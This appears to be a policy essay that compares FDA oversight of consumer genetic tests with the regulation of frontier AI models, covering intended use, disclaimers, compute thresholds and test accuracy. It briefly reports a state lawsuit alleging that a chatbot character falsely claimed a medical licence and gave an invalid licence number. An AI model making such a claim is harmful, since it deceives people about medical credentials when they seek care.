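# Lessons from the regulation of consumer genetic tests for governing widely released AI models

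## Consumer genetic tests, frontier AI models and their regulators

A direct-to-consumer (DTC) genetic test is a DNA test that people can buy and get results from without a doctor's order. Companies began selling these tests widely in the United States in 2007, and several offered predictions about disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, halted the market leader's health reports in 2013 and then allowed them back a few at a time. Since late 2022, the public has also been able to get personal answers from large AI models without going through a professional. In 2026 the US government began examining the most capable models before release, and in June it temporarily forced two of them off the market.

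Officials and critics have since argued over whether AI needs its own "FDA", and most of them have drug regulation in mind. Genetic tests are a less familiar precedent, but regulating them required the FDA to work out, in public and over several years, how to oversee a product that consists of information.

### From saliva to a risk report

Human DNA is a chain of about three billion chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. A gene is a stretch of that chain with a function, usually to encode a protein. Any two people share almost all of the sequence. A variant is a place where people differ, and some versions of some variants change the risk of disease. A person inherits one copy of most genes from each parent, so they may carry a given version once, twice or not at all.

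The customer spits into a tube and posts it to a laboratory. Technicians extract the DNA, copy it, break it into fragments and wash the fragments over a chip, a small slide with hundreds of thousands of microscopic patches. Each patch holds short synthetic strands that match the DNA beside one chosen variant, and fragments with the matching sequence stick there. A fluorescent dye then marks the variant in a colour that depends on its version, and a scanner records the colours. The test from 23andMe, the best-known seller, covers more than 500,000 variants, according to MDedge's *FDA clears direct-to-consumer marketing of genetic risk tests*. That is roughly one position in every six thousand in the genome, and the company gets no direct reading of the rest.

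In the last step, interpretation, the company picks a few variants for each health report, draws on published studies of them and writes a standard text for each possible result. 23andMe's report on Parkinson's disease covers two variants, one in the gene LRRK2 and one in the gene GBA. It shows whether a customer has a variant that raises her risk, but not her overall chance of the disease, which also depends on other genes, her surroundings and how she lives, as the FDA's public guide *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* explains. A negative result does not rule out a raised risk, because a customer may have a variant that the report does not cover. The company's first report on the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 covered three variants, which occur mostly in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, and most BRCA variants in the general population are not among them.

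Besides these risk reports, companies sell carrier tests and drug-response tests. A carrier test shows whether a healthy adult has one abnormal copy of a gene that causes disease only in people with two. If both parents have one such copy, each child has a 25% chance of the disease. A drug-response (pharmacogenetic) test detects genetic variants that affect how the body processes medicines.

### What a frontier model is and how people get one

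A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that a model may therefore leave the frontier without changing, because better ones have appeared. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders.

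A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers using huge quantities of text, code and images. When a user later types a request, the trained model generates a response piece by piece. The same request can produce a different response each time.

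AI models reach the public in three ways. Most people use an app or website such as ChatGPT. Businesses often use a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers. A customer of a bank or clinic may therefore be using a frontier model without knowing it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify.

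The important difference for a regulator is who holds the weights. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the company began disabling both for every customer that day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could do so because the models ran on computers it controlled. Four days later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. Z.ai can take down its download page, but it cannot switch off copies other people have made.

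### The regulators

US law treats a product sold for diagnosing or predicting disease as a medical device, even if all the customer ever handles is a plastic tube and a web page. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, have little potential for harm. Their makers must meet general controls: they register with the agency, follow manufacturing and labelling rules and report certain injuries and malfunctions. For class II devices the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device, such as set tests and labels. Class III takes in devices that sustain life, many implants, and others whose risks the lesser controls cannot contain. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* lists several routes to market, of which four matter here:

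- **Exemption:** the maker may sell without asking first, but must still obey the rules for that type of device.
- **510(k) clearance:** the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold.
- **De novo classification:** the FDA assesses a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predecessor to compare it with.
- **Premarket approval:** the maker of a class III device submits scientific evidence that it is safe and effective, under the most demanding review.

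According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, the law automatically places a device of a type not sold before 1976 in class III, the most strictly regulated class, however mild its risks. De novo classification can move such a device to a lower class. 23andMe used this route for its first four authorisations, as the "DEN" prefix on their file numbers shows.

When the FDA reviews a consumer test, it checks whether the test reliably measures what it is supposed to measure (analytical validity) and whether the measurement predicts a state of health (clinical validity). The agency also examines the company's claims and checks whether a lay reader can understand the report.

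The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, including false advertising. Its authority covers sellers of both genetic tests and AI models. The FTC does not license products and normally acts only after a company has made its claims to the public.

The government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. NIST's release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying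 capabilities. The centre's official NIST page now has a new name for it in the title, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording matches a September 2026 order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

CAISI is much weaker than the FDA. It works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and its listed tasks do not include blocking a release. The Department of Commerce issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models under export control law, which Congress wrote to restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology.

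### The two histories

According to Greely (2020), in *The Future of DTC Genomics and the Law*, the genetic testing business effectively began on 19 November 2007, when 23andMe opened to the public. By October 2013 the company offered 254 health-related tests. Each had some peer-reviewed research behind it, though Greely judges most of it very limited. The Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, said that over the industry's first decade or so the FDA ignored it, worried about it, paused it, limited it and finally seemed to encourage it.

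The trade and science press followed the return of the health reports. G2 Intelligence covered the 2015 relaunch, and Kwon's *FDA OKs Marketing of DTC Genetic Health-Risk Tests* covered the disease risks. *23andMe Scores FDA Nod for First DTC Genetic Test on Cancer Risk* (Mulero, 2018) covered the cancer variants, and Genomes2People (2018) covered the drug-response reports. Testing AI models before release predates the events of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for such testing since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes in arguing that voluntary testing is enough.

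| Date | Product | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Genetic tests | 23andMe begins selling to the public |
| 2012 | Genetic tests | Its two rivals in health testing, Navigenics and deCODEme, leave the market |
| November 2013 | Genetic tests | After an FDA warning letter, 23andMe stops offering health reports in the US |
| February 2015 | Genetic tests | The FDA authorises a carrier test for one disease, Bloom syndrome |
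| October 2015 | Genetic tests | 23andMe relaunches with carrier reports |
| April 2017 | Genetic tests | The FDA authorises risk reports for ten conditions |
| March 2018 | Genetic tests | The FDA authorises a report on three BRCA variants |
| October 2018 | Genetic tests | The FDA authorises drug-response reports |
| 2019 | AI models | OpenAI releases its text generator GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse |
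| November 2022 | AI models | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| October 2023 | AI models | President Biden signs an order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results |
| March 2025 | Genetic tests | 23andMe files for bankruptcy |
| April 2026 | AI models | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with advanced hacking ability |
| 2 June 2026 | AI models | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on government access to models before release |
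| 12 June 2026 | AI models | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5; it later withdraws the restrictions |
| 26 June 2026 | AI models | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request; clearance for a broad launch follows in July |
| August 2026 | AI models | The administration reportedly completes its review framework without publishing it |

Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in mid-October, so even the list of models it covered was in doubt.

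### The idea of an "FDA for AI"

The lawyer Andrew Tutt wrote the best-known early version of the proposal in a 2017 law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms*. He wanted a federal agency that would sort algorithms into classes by complexity and capacity for harm, set standards for them, and keep some off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective in trials.

The idea came up in Congress six years later, at a Senate hearing in May 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a new agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also testified, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment.

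*We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Javorsky, makes the fullest use of the FDA's history. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. In 1937 a badly formulated antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and a year later Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress also made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. Javorsky wants AI developers to bear the same burden of proof, undergo audits and report harms after release. She concedes that the FDA's approach has drawbacks. Between 1950 and 2010 the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold, and she attributes part of the decline to regulators, who suffer for a bad approval and gain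 little from a bold one.

An administration that had opposed AI licensing brought the comparison into government policy. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models that might create security weaknesses should be released to the public after they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported the remark as part of a reversal caused by Mythos. Bloomberg Law reported it the same day in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

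Executive Order 14409, which followed, was much less strict than drug approval, at least on paper. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. In the order's text, the president disclaimed any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress argues that the restrictions on Anthropic ten days later turned the voluntary scheme into a licensing system.

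### Why a genetic test is a closer comparison than a drug

A drug acts on the body chemically, so its effect is much the same whether or not the patient has read the leaflet, and a clinical trial can measure that effect directly. A genetic test affects health only through what people conclude from the result and what they do next. For example, a man who reads that he processes a certain class of medicines slowly might halve his prescribed dose and have a stroke as a result. The FDA's terms for 23andMe's drug-response reports address this danger by saying that customers should not use the reports to start, stop or change a treatment. A chatbot's answer to the same man's question would cause harm in the same way. Regulators of both products therefore have to consider wording and how ordinary people read, which matter much less in judging whether a pill is toxic.

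Consumer genetic tests and AI chatbots also both reached the public before regulators stepped in. New drugs have had to pass FDA review before sale since 1938, but 23andMe sold tests for six years before the FDA stopped its health reports, so the agency was taking away something customers already had. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, a figure Javorsky cites, and no law required anyone outside the company to examine it first. The parallel is weaker for 2026 models. Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so the June order affected a product that officials had already had a chance to examine.

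The analogy is limited because reviewers can check a genetic test far more completely than a frontier model, and no regulatory design can remove that difference. The Bloom syndrome test concerns one variant in one gene, so a reviewer can ask the company to run it on samples whose true result is known, count the errors and read every text that a customer could receive. Even the 254 tests of 2013 could be reviewed one by one. A frontier model can draft a will, explain a blood result and repair software, and its users will think of tasks that its developer did not foresee, so testers can only try a sample of its uses. Anthropic, the government and outside groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and someone still found a way around them that worried the Commerce Department, although Anthropic considered it narrow and harmless.

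Frontier models can also act, by writing and running code, whereas a genetic report only gives people information to act on. The person a model harms may be a stranger to the user.

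## Which products fall under review

Under US law, the FDA can review a genetic test before sale only if the test is a medical device. That depends mainly on its intended use, meaning the purpose the seller gives it. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, reagent or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", in treating or preventing disease, or in affecting the structure or functions of the body. In *The Regulation of Polygenic Risk Scores*, Park and Cohen (2024) call genetic tests clear examples of in vitro diagnostic devices, a category that covers equipment for examining samples taken from the body.

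One saliva sample can therefore produce both a regulated and an unregulated report. A company can tell a customer that her ancestors probably came from Scandinavia and that she has a raised risk of Parkinson's disease, using the same tube, the same chip and mostly the same laboratory work. Only the Parkinson's report falls within the definition of a medical device, because the ancestry report has no medical purpose. Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) explained that 23andMe's marketing of its health reports brought its saliva tube within the definition, though some lawyers doubted that such a tube could be a device. Reports on caffeine response and similar low-risk traits are borderline cases, and the FDA generally does not review them before sale.

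### Information or diagnosis

The sellers replied that they supplied information and left diagnosis to doctors. They reported what published studies had found about a customer's variants, but did not examine customers or prescribe anything. G2 Intelligence reported that supporters spoke of a right to explore the data in one's own DNA. AJMC's *FDA Tells Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing Company to Halt Marketing* quotes the journalist David Dobbs as saying that 23andMe and most of its customers saw information that a person has every right to know, while the FDA saw medical advice.

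The defence has some force, because anyone may print in a textbook that people with a certain LRRK2 variant have a higher risk of Parkinson's disease. But a reader cannot learn from a textbook whether she has the variant. The company analysed each customer's sample, applied the general finding to that customer and charged for doing so. This is much closer to diagnostic laboratory work than to publishing.

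In 2010, after years of leaving the industry alone, the FDA treated consumer genetic test kits as medical devices. DOTmed reported at the time that the agency did so because the kits' makers intended them for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In May the San Diego company Pathway Genomics announced that it would sell kits in the national drugstore chain Walgreens. Walgreens backed out after the FDA wrote to Pathway, according to California Healthline's *FDA To Oversee Genetic Test Kits Aimed at Consumers*. On 10 June the agency wrote to five more companies: 23andMe, Navigenics, deCODE Genetics, Knome and Illumina. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Asserts Authority Over Genetic Test Products Sold Directly to Consumers* (2010) reports that the FDA asked them for premarket submissions for products they were already selling.

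The letters did not order anyone to stop selling, according to Xconomy's *Genetic Testing Companies in San Diego, Boston, & San Francisco*, but one California hospital group suspended its sales of 23andMe kits. 23andMe kept its health reports on the market until the 2013 warning letter.

Illumina received its letter as the supplier of a chip that consumer testing companies used. The chip's label restricted it to research, but the FDA objected that Illumina knew its customers were using it for diagnosis. So the agency was prepared to disregard a label when the maker's dealings contradicted it.

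### The gap for laboratory-developed tests

Many genetic tests also escaped FDA review because they were laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself without selling a kit to anyone else. A hospital, for example, might build its own test for an inherited heart condition and use it on its patients' samples. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Current Landscape of Consumer Genomics* (2020), the lawyer Gail Javitt explained that the FDA claimed authority over these tests but mostly chose not to use it, a policy called enforcement discretion. A separate federal law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, governs laboratory quality and requires laboratories to document analytical validity, but not to prove that a variant predicts disease.

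Two tests for the same variant could face very different scrutiny, depending on whether the maker shipped a test kit or tested samples it received. In 2010 the FDA refused to put consumer tests in the lenient category, saying that the companies had not developed and run them within a single laboratory.

The agency tried several times to close the gap. In 2006 and 2007 it drafted guidance for tests that use a proprietary algorithm to combine several biological markers into a risk score, but never finalised it. In 2016 it shelved a broader framework to give Congress time to legislate. In May 2024 it issued a rule that added laboratories to the definition of a test manufacturer and phased out enforcement discretion over four years.

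The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued the FDA. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas struck down the whole rule. He held that laboratory-developed tests are professional services, not articles covered by the definition of a device, and that Congress had dealt with laboratories in a separate law on laboratory quality. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulation.

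An AI company could make the same argument, since a customer of a hosted chatbot receives answers rather than a physical article. But it would be harder to defend, because in 2016 Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device. That exclusion would have been pointless if software could not be a device.

### Whether a general-purpose model has an intended use

A more serious objection to using device law for AI is that the regulator's power depends on a product's stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single stated use. The regulator therefore either has no power over the model or, if every foreseeable use counts, has power over everything that anyone does with it. The FDA recognises part of this difficulty. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) listed uncertainty about the limits of intended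 use among the risks, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

The opening premise is too narrow, because the FDA's own regulation lets it infer intent from a product's design and how the seller distributes it, as well as from what the seller writes. The premise about general-purpose models is true of the models themselves, but not of many products that contain them. Regulators can therefore review one function at a time instead of either missing the model or regulating everything. The FDA already does this for software that mixes medical and ordinary functions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency proposes to treat AI the same way, evaluating the finished medical device and not the general-purpose model underneath.

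How far review extends depends on the product. Suppose a man photographs a dark mole on his arm and wants to know whether it is cancer.

**An app sold as a skin-cancer checker** is a device. The 2016 exclusion covers software that supports medical decisions only if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information such as symptoms and clinical guidelines, must advise a health professional, and must let that professional check the basis of the advice. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance revised in January, a phone snapshot counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. The app also advises a patient, so it fails at least two of the conditions.

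The FDA's guidance on wellness products, revised the same month, does not exempt the app either. The agency relaxed its approach to products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). But references to a disease can still bring low-risk software under oversight (JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*). After a warning letter in August 2025 about software that claimed to assess the risk of falls and cognitive decline, the law firm AGG advised companies in *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?* that using the words "detect", "predict" or "screen" can make a product count as a device.

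**A general chatbot.** The man could upload the same photograph to ChatGPT and get much the same answer, but its maker has not sold it as a cancer test. On the day the January guidance came out, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said on television that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation, naming ChatGPT and Google. He added that the agency would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). The FDA had rejected this same information-only defence for genetic tests.

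Makary's television remark is hard to reconcile with the FDA's written guidance, which states that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. The two are consistent only if the agency regards the chatbot's medical answers as unintended, or as a device function that it chooses not to pursue. Neither position is secure, because a television remark does not bind later commissioners. Makary resigned in May 2026, and the acting commissioner who followed him resigned with effect from 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

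Meanwhile, states have started to act under other laws. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users create and talk to artificial characters. The state alleges that one character claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave an investigator an invalid licence number. Akin's *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* (2026) describes the legal theory, which is that the chatbot engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine. The advantage of this theory is that the state can rely on what the chatbot did without having to show what the company intended the product for.

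In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot that uses medical records customers upload. OpenAI offers it as help with understanding test results and preparing for appointments, but says on its website that the service "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer cannot exempt the product from medical device law. The FDA may also consider how customers use the product and how OpenAI designed it. They contend that diagnosis is part of the design if OpenAI knows people will ask for diagnoses and builds nothing to prevent it.

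That last step is too broad, since an ordinary search engine also does nothing to stop people diagnosing themselves. Better evidence is that OpenAI chose to connect a chatbot to people's medical records and offer to explain their test results, which gives it a health purpose of some kind. Whether that purpose is diagnostic depends on the function. Explaining what potassium does in the body is education, and the FDA has no reason to review it. Telling a woman with kidney disease that her potassium level is safe, and that she need not call her doctor, is a recommendation about her own care. On the FDA's reading of the statute, software that does this is a device.

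The FDA has not settled which products fall under review. In its August discussion paper, the agency proposed ranking functions by how independently the software acts and by how much damage a wrong answer could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the steps on the first scale, from output that directs no action to fully autonomous action. But as Covington notes, the agency did not say which functions count as devices. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its page introducing the paper, the agency says it is neither changing policy nor taking a view on whether it has the legal authority for these ideas.

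Commenters want the boundary in different places. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to keep "device" within the statutory definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. In early November, with hundreds of comments in hand, the FDA still had its policy to write, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

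The intended-use method can handle an app and could handle a health section, but the mole example shows that it fails for a plain chatbot, which can answer medical questions even if its maker makes no medical claims. When 23andMe withdrew its health reports in 2013, new customers also stopped getting its disease predictions, because somebody at the company had to write each report. OpenAI could delete every reference to health from its marketing and ChatGPT would still answer questions about moles. A rule that depends on claims therefore puts the heaviest burden on the company that openly offers a medical product. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, none of which used generative AI. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

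### What a disclaimer is worth

A disclaimer should not decide whether a genetic test or a chatbot falls under review, because sellers can easily add one and have every reason to. The FDA gave little weight to Illumina's research-only label when the company's customers were selling health reports. It treats advertising similarly. In one case summarised in Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities* (2026), the agency found a promotion misleading despite printed warnings about a study's limits. That case concerned whether an advertisement misled, not whether a product was a device, but the same reasoning applies because a disclaimer does not cancel the impression that the rest of the product creates.

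OpenAI's documents illustrate the problem. In November 2025 Law360 reported that the company's updated usage policy prohibited using its products for medical advice, and two months later the company launched ChatGPT Health.

Ignoring disclaimers altogether would also be a mistake. The maker of a kitchen scale should be able to say that it is not for measuring medicines, and a firm should not become a medical device manufacturer because some customers misuse its product. Similarly, under the FDA's regulation, a company with an authorised device is not treated as intending a new use merely because it knows that health professionals use the device in another way.

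The sensible test is whether the product behaves as its disclaimer describes. An ancestry company that disclaims medical use and calculates no disease risks passes. To test a chatbot, a regulator could submit several hundred photographs of moles and count how often it gives a diagnosis or reassures the user, and how often it declines and refers the user to a doctor. If it usually gives a diagnosis, the disclaimer misdescribes the product and deserves no weight. This test would take modest work and would give companies a reason to make their products match their disclaimers.

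### Thresholds of compute and capability

Some AI rules select models by the amount of computation used to train them rather than by their purpose, counting individual arithmetic operations such as multiplications. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

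For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold and below California's.

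A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and the figure does not depend on how the model is marketed. A compute threshold also covers a model before anyone has found a use for it, which a test based on intended use cannot do. But the threshold measures the computation used in training rather than the danger the model poses. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model so that only 37 billion parameters work on any one token, and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under both thresholds. Yet in January 2025, R1, a reasoning model built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's leading public model on mathematics and coding tests. The threshold also leaves out the extra computation a model uses while answering, which can improve its performance considerably. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the European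 Commission to designate a model below the threshold on other evidence.

Genetic testing suggests that a numerical threshold can be a crude way to choose which products to review. If the FDA had regulated every chip that reads more than, say, 100,000 variants, it would have covered companies that only trace ancestry and missed a test for three BRCA variants, which a woman might use to make a decision about surgery.

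Measured capability is a more direct criterion. Under Executive Order 14409, officials are to use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which systems count as covered frontier models. A small, efficient model could therefore be covered while a large, harmless one is not. However, nobody can know whether a model is covered until it has been built and tested, and developers cannot check their own models against a secret standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if the criteria are narrow or if major developers decline to take part, as the order allows. Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model could give dangerous medical advice to millions of people and still score too low to be covered.

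Neither kind of threshold would help the man with the mole. The image model in a skin-cancer app may need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations to train and have no hacking ability, but device law covers it. Device law does not cover a model that can break into a hospital's computers, because nobody sells that model to diagnose or treat disease.

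## What it means for a prediction to be accurate

A regulator reviewing a skin-cancer app or a genetic report on Parkinson's disease has to decide what counts as evidence that the product works. Geneticists divide this question into three parts. Analytical validity is how reliably a test reads a variant, and clinical validity is how well that variant predicts the disease or drug response. The FDA checks these two. Clinical utility is whether people who use the result end up better off than they would have been without it.

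A genetic test can detect a variant correctly and still mislead customers about what it means. *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018) describes three patients whose consumer data contained N372H, a variant in the gene BRCA2. Ambry Genetics, the clinical laboratory where the researchers worked, retested the patients and found the variant in all three, so the original readings were correct. But the testing company or an outside interpretation service had labelled the variant "increased risk". Ambry and several other laboratories class it as benign, and its frequency in population databases is about 24%, far too high for the cause of a rare cancer syndrome. The label therefore had no clinical validity. It also had no utility, since a woman who responded with extra scans or surgery would be treating a risk that the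 variant does not pose.

Other BRCA variants do well on all three counts. They greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and a carrier can choose closer screening or preventive surgery. Park and Cohen point out that the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, still recommends BRCA testing only for women whose history or ancestry puts them at higher risk. Late-onset Alzheimer's disease is a harder case because the variant in 23andMe's report does predict a higher risk, but customers have no proven way to prevent the disease. The value of knowing depends largely on what they would do with the warning.

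### Why most positive results for a rare variant can be wrong

Laboratories usually describe a test's performance with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of carriers that the test detects, and specificity is the share of non-carriers that it correctly clears. A customer with a positive result needs a different figure, the chance that she really has the variant. This is the positive predictive value:

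positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

A company can truthfully report high sensitivity and specificity for a genetic test even when most of the test's positive results are wrong. If 100 of 1,000,000 customers carry a certain variant, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will detect 99 of the carriers. It will also give false positives to 0.1% of the other 999,900 people, or about 1,000 people. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 positive results, or 9%, will be correct.

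The same test does far better on a variant that is common among the people who take it. About 2% to 2.5% of people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent have one of the three BRCA variants in 23andMe's first report on those genes. The right-hand column below uses the higher figure.

| | Rare variant | Variant carried by 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Carriers | 100 | 25,000 |
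| True positives | 99 | 24,750 |
| False positives | about 1,000 | 975 |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 96% |

The test itself is identical in both columns. A regulator therefore cannot judge an accuracy figure without knowing who will take the test.

### How well consumer chips read DNA

Gene chips make the problem worse because they are least reliable on the rarest variants. The software that interprets a chip groups people whose dye signals look alike. If thousands of people carry a variant, they form a clear cluster. A lone carrier appears as a single point away from everyone else, but so can a non-carrier whose chip has a blemish.

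*Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (Weedon, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) examined how a variant's rarity affects chip accuracy, using data from 49,908 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British research project. The researchers checked each chip reading against sequencing, which reads the DNA base by base. The chips were about 99% accurate on every measure for common variants. For variants with a frequency below 0.001%, sequencing confirmed only 16% of 4,757 positive readings.

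The chips reported harmful BRCA variants in 889 people, and sequencing confirmed them in 37, a positive predictive value of 4.2%. The value was 0.7% for one of the two chip designs and 16.9% for the other. The chips also missed 70 of the 107 people who had a BRCA variant they were designed to detect. Because of these errors, people with a positive chip result had only slightly higher odds of a BRCA-related cancer than other participants, and the difference could have been due to chance. People with a positive sequencing result had about four times the odds.

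The chip's maker, Thermo Fisher, responded with better software. Most false readings came from small irregularities on the chip's surface, so the new program compares duplicate probes for the same variant. If they disagree and the signal looks wrong for a carrier, it records "no call" instead of a positive. Mizrahi-Man, Woehrmann and colleagues report in *Novel genotyping algorithms for rare variants* (2022) that this raised the positive predictive value for the rarest variants from 16% to 67% and kept 99.6% of the true positives, so much of the original error had come from recording a positive where the software should have recorded "no call".

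Companies check the variants in their FDA-authorised health reports more carefully than the rest of the chip's output, which many of them let customers download as raw data. Weedon and colleagues found at least one false positive for a rare harmful variant in the raw data of 20 of 21 customers of 23andMe. Tandy-Connor's team examined samples from 49 patients with worrying raw data and could not confirm 17 of 43 variants, which is the source of a widely quoted 40% false-positive rate. The sample was small, included only people who already had a positive result, and came from a laboratory that sells confirmatory tests. All 13 positives for the common Ashkenazi variants proved correct. Because these figures describe raw data, they are not error rates for the authorised health reports.

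Desai, Barrows and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening*, found the same split in a larger group. Of 154 people whose consumer data showed one of the three Ashkenazi variants, one had a false positive. Of 78 people whose data showed some other harmful BRCA variant, 70 had a false positive. Some of these researchers also worked for a testing company, Invitae, but a commercial interest in finding errors would not explain why errors were so rare for the three Ashkenazi variants and so common for the others. Approving a chip as a whole therefore achieves little, and a regulator has to look at each variant the company reports.

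False positives can lead to serious treatment. *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* describes people whose consumer test results led them to believe that they or their child might have a potentially fatal heart condition, and some went as far as surgery.

### When companies disagree about the same person

A company can predict disease risk badly even if its chip reads every variant correctly. For common diseases, the early sellers combined several variants into one risk estimate, and each company chose its own variants and formula. None of the three main sellers, 23andMe, Navigenics and deCODEme, put the details of its calculations online. In a 2014 paper, Kalf and colleagues reconstructed the formulas from the studies the companies cited and used them to estimate the risk of six diseases in simulated people.

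The team measured predictive ability with the AUC, the probability that a formula assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who develops the disease than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. According to the team's later paper, *Proprietary Algorithms for Polygenic Risk*, the three companies did about equally well across a population. They predicted Crohn's disease and a common form of blindness fairly well (0.75 to 0.80) and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, hardly at all (0.58 to 0.62). Yet the companies' risk estimates for the same person differed by an amount the team called unacceptable.

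Two tests can be equally accurate across a population and still give the same person conflicting results. Suppose two variants are equally common and each doubles the risk of a disease, but each company uses only one of them. Their formulas will have the same AUC, but a customer who has just one of the variants will get a warning from one company and reassurance from the other. Government investigators found such conflicts when they bought tests themselves. *Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing*, a systematic review of research on the industry, summarises a comparison in which two companies agreed half the time or less on five people's risks for 13 diseases. A regulator who saw only the population figures would have had no reason to suspect these disagreements.

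### False reassurance

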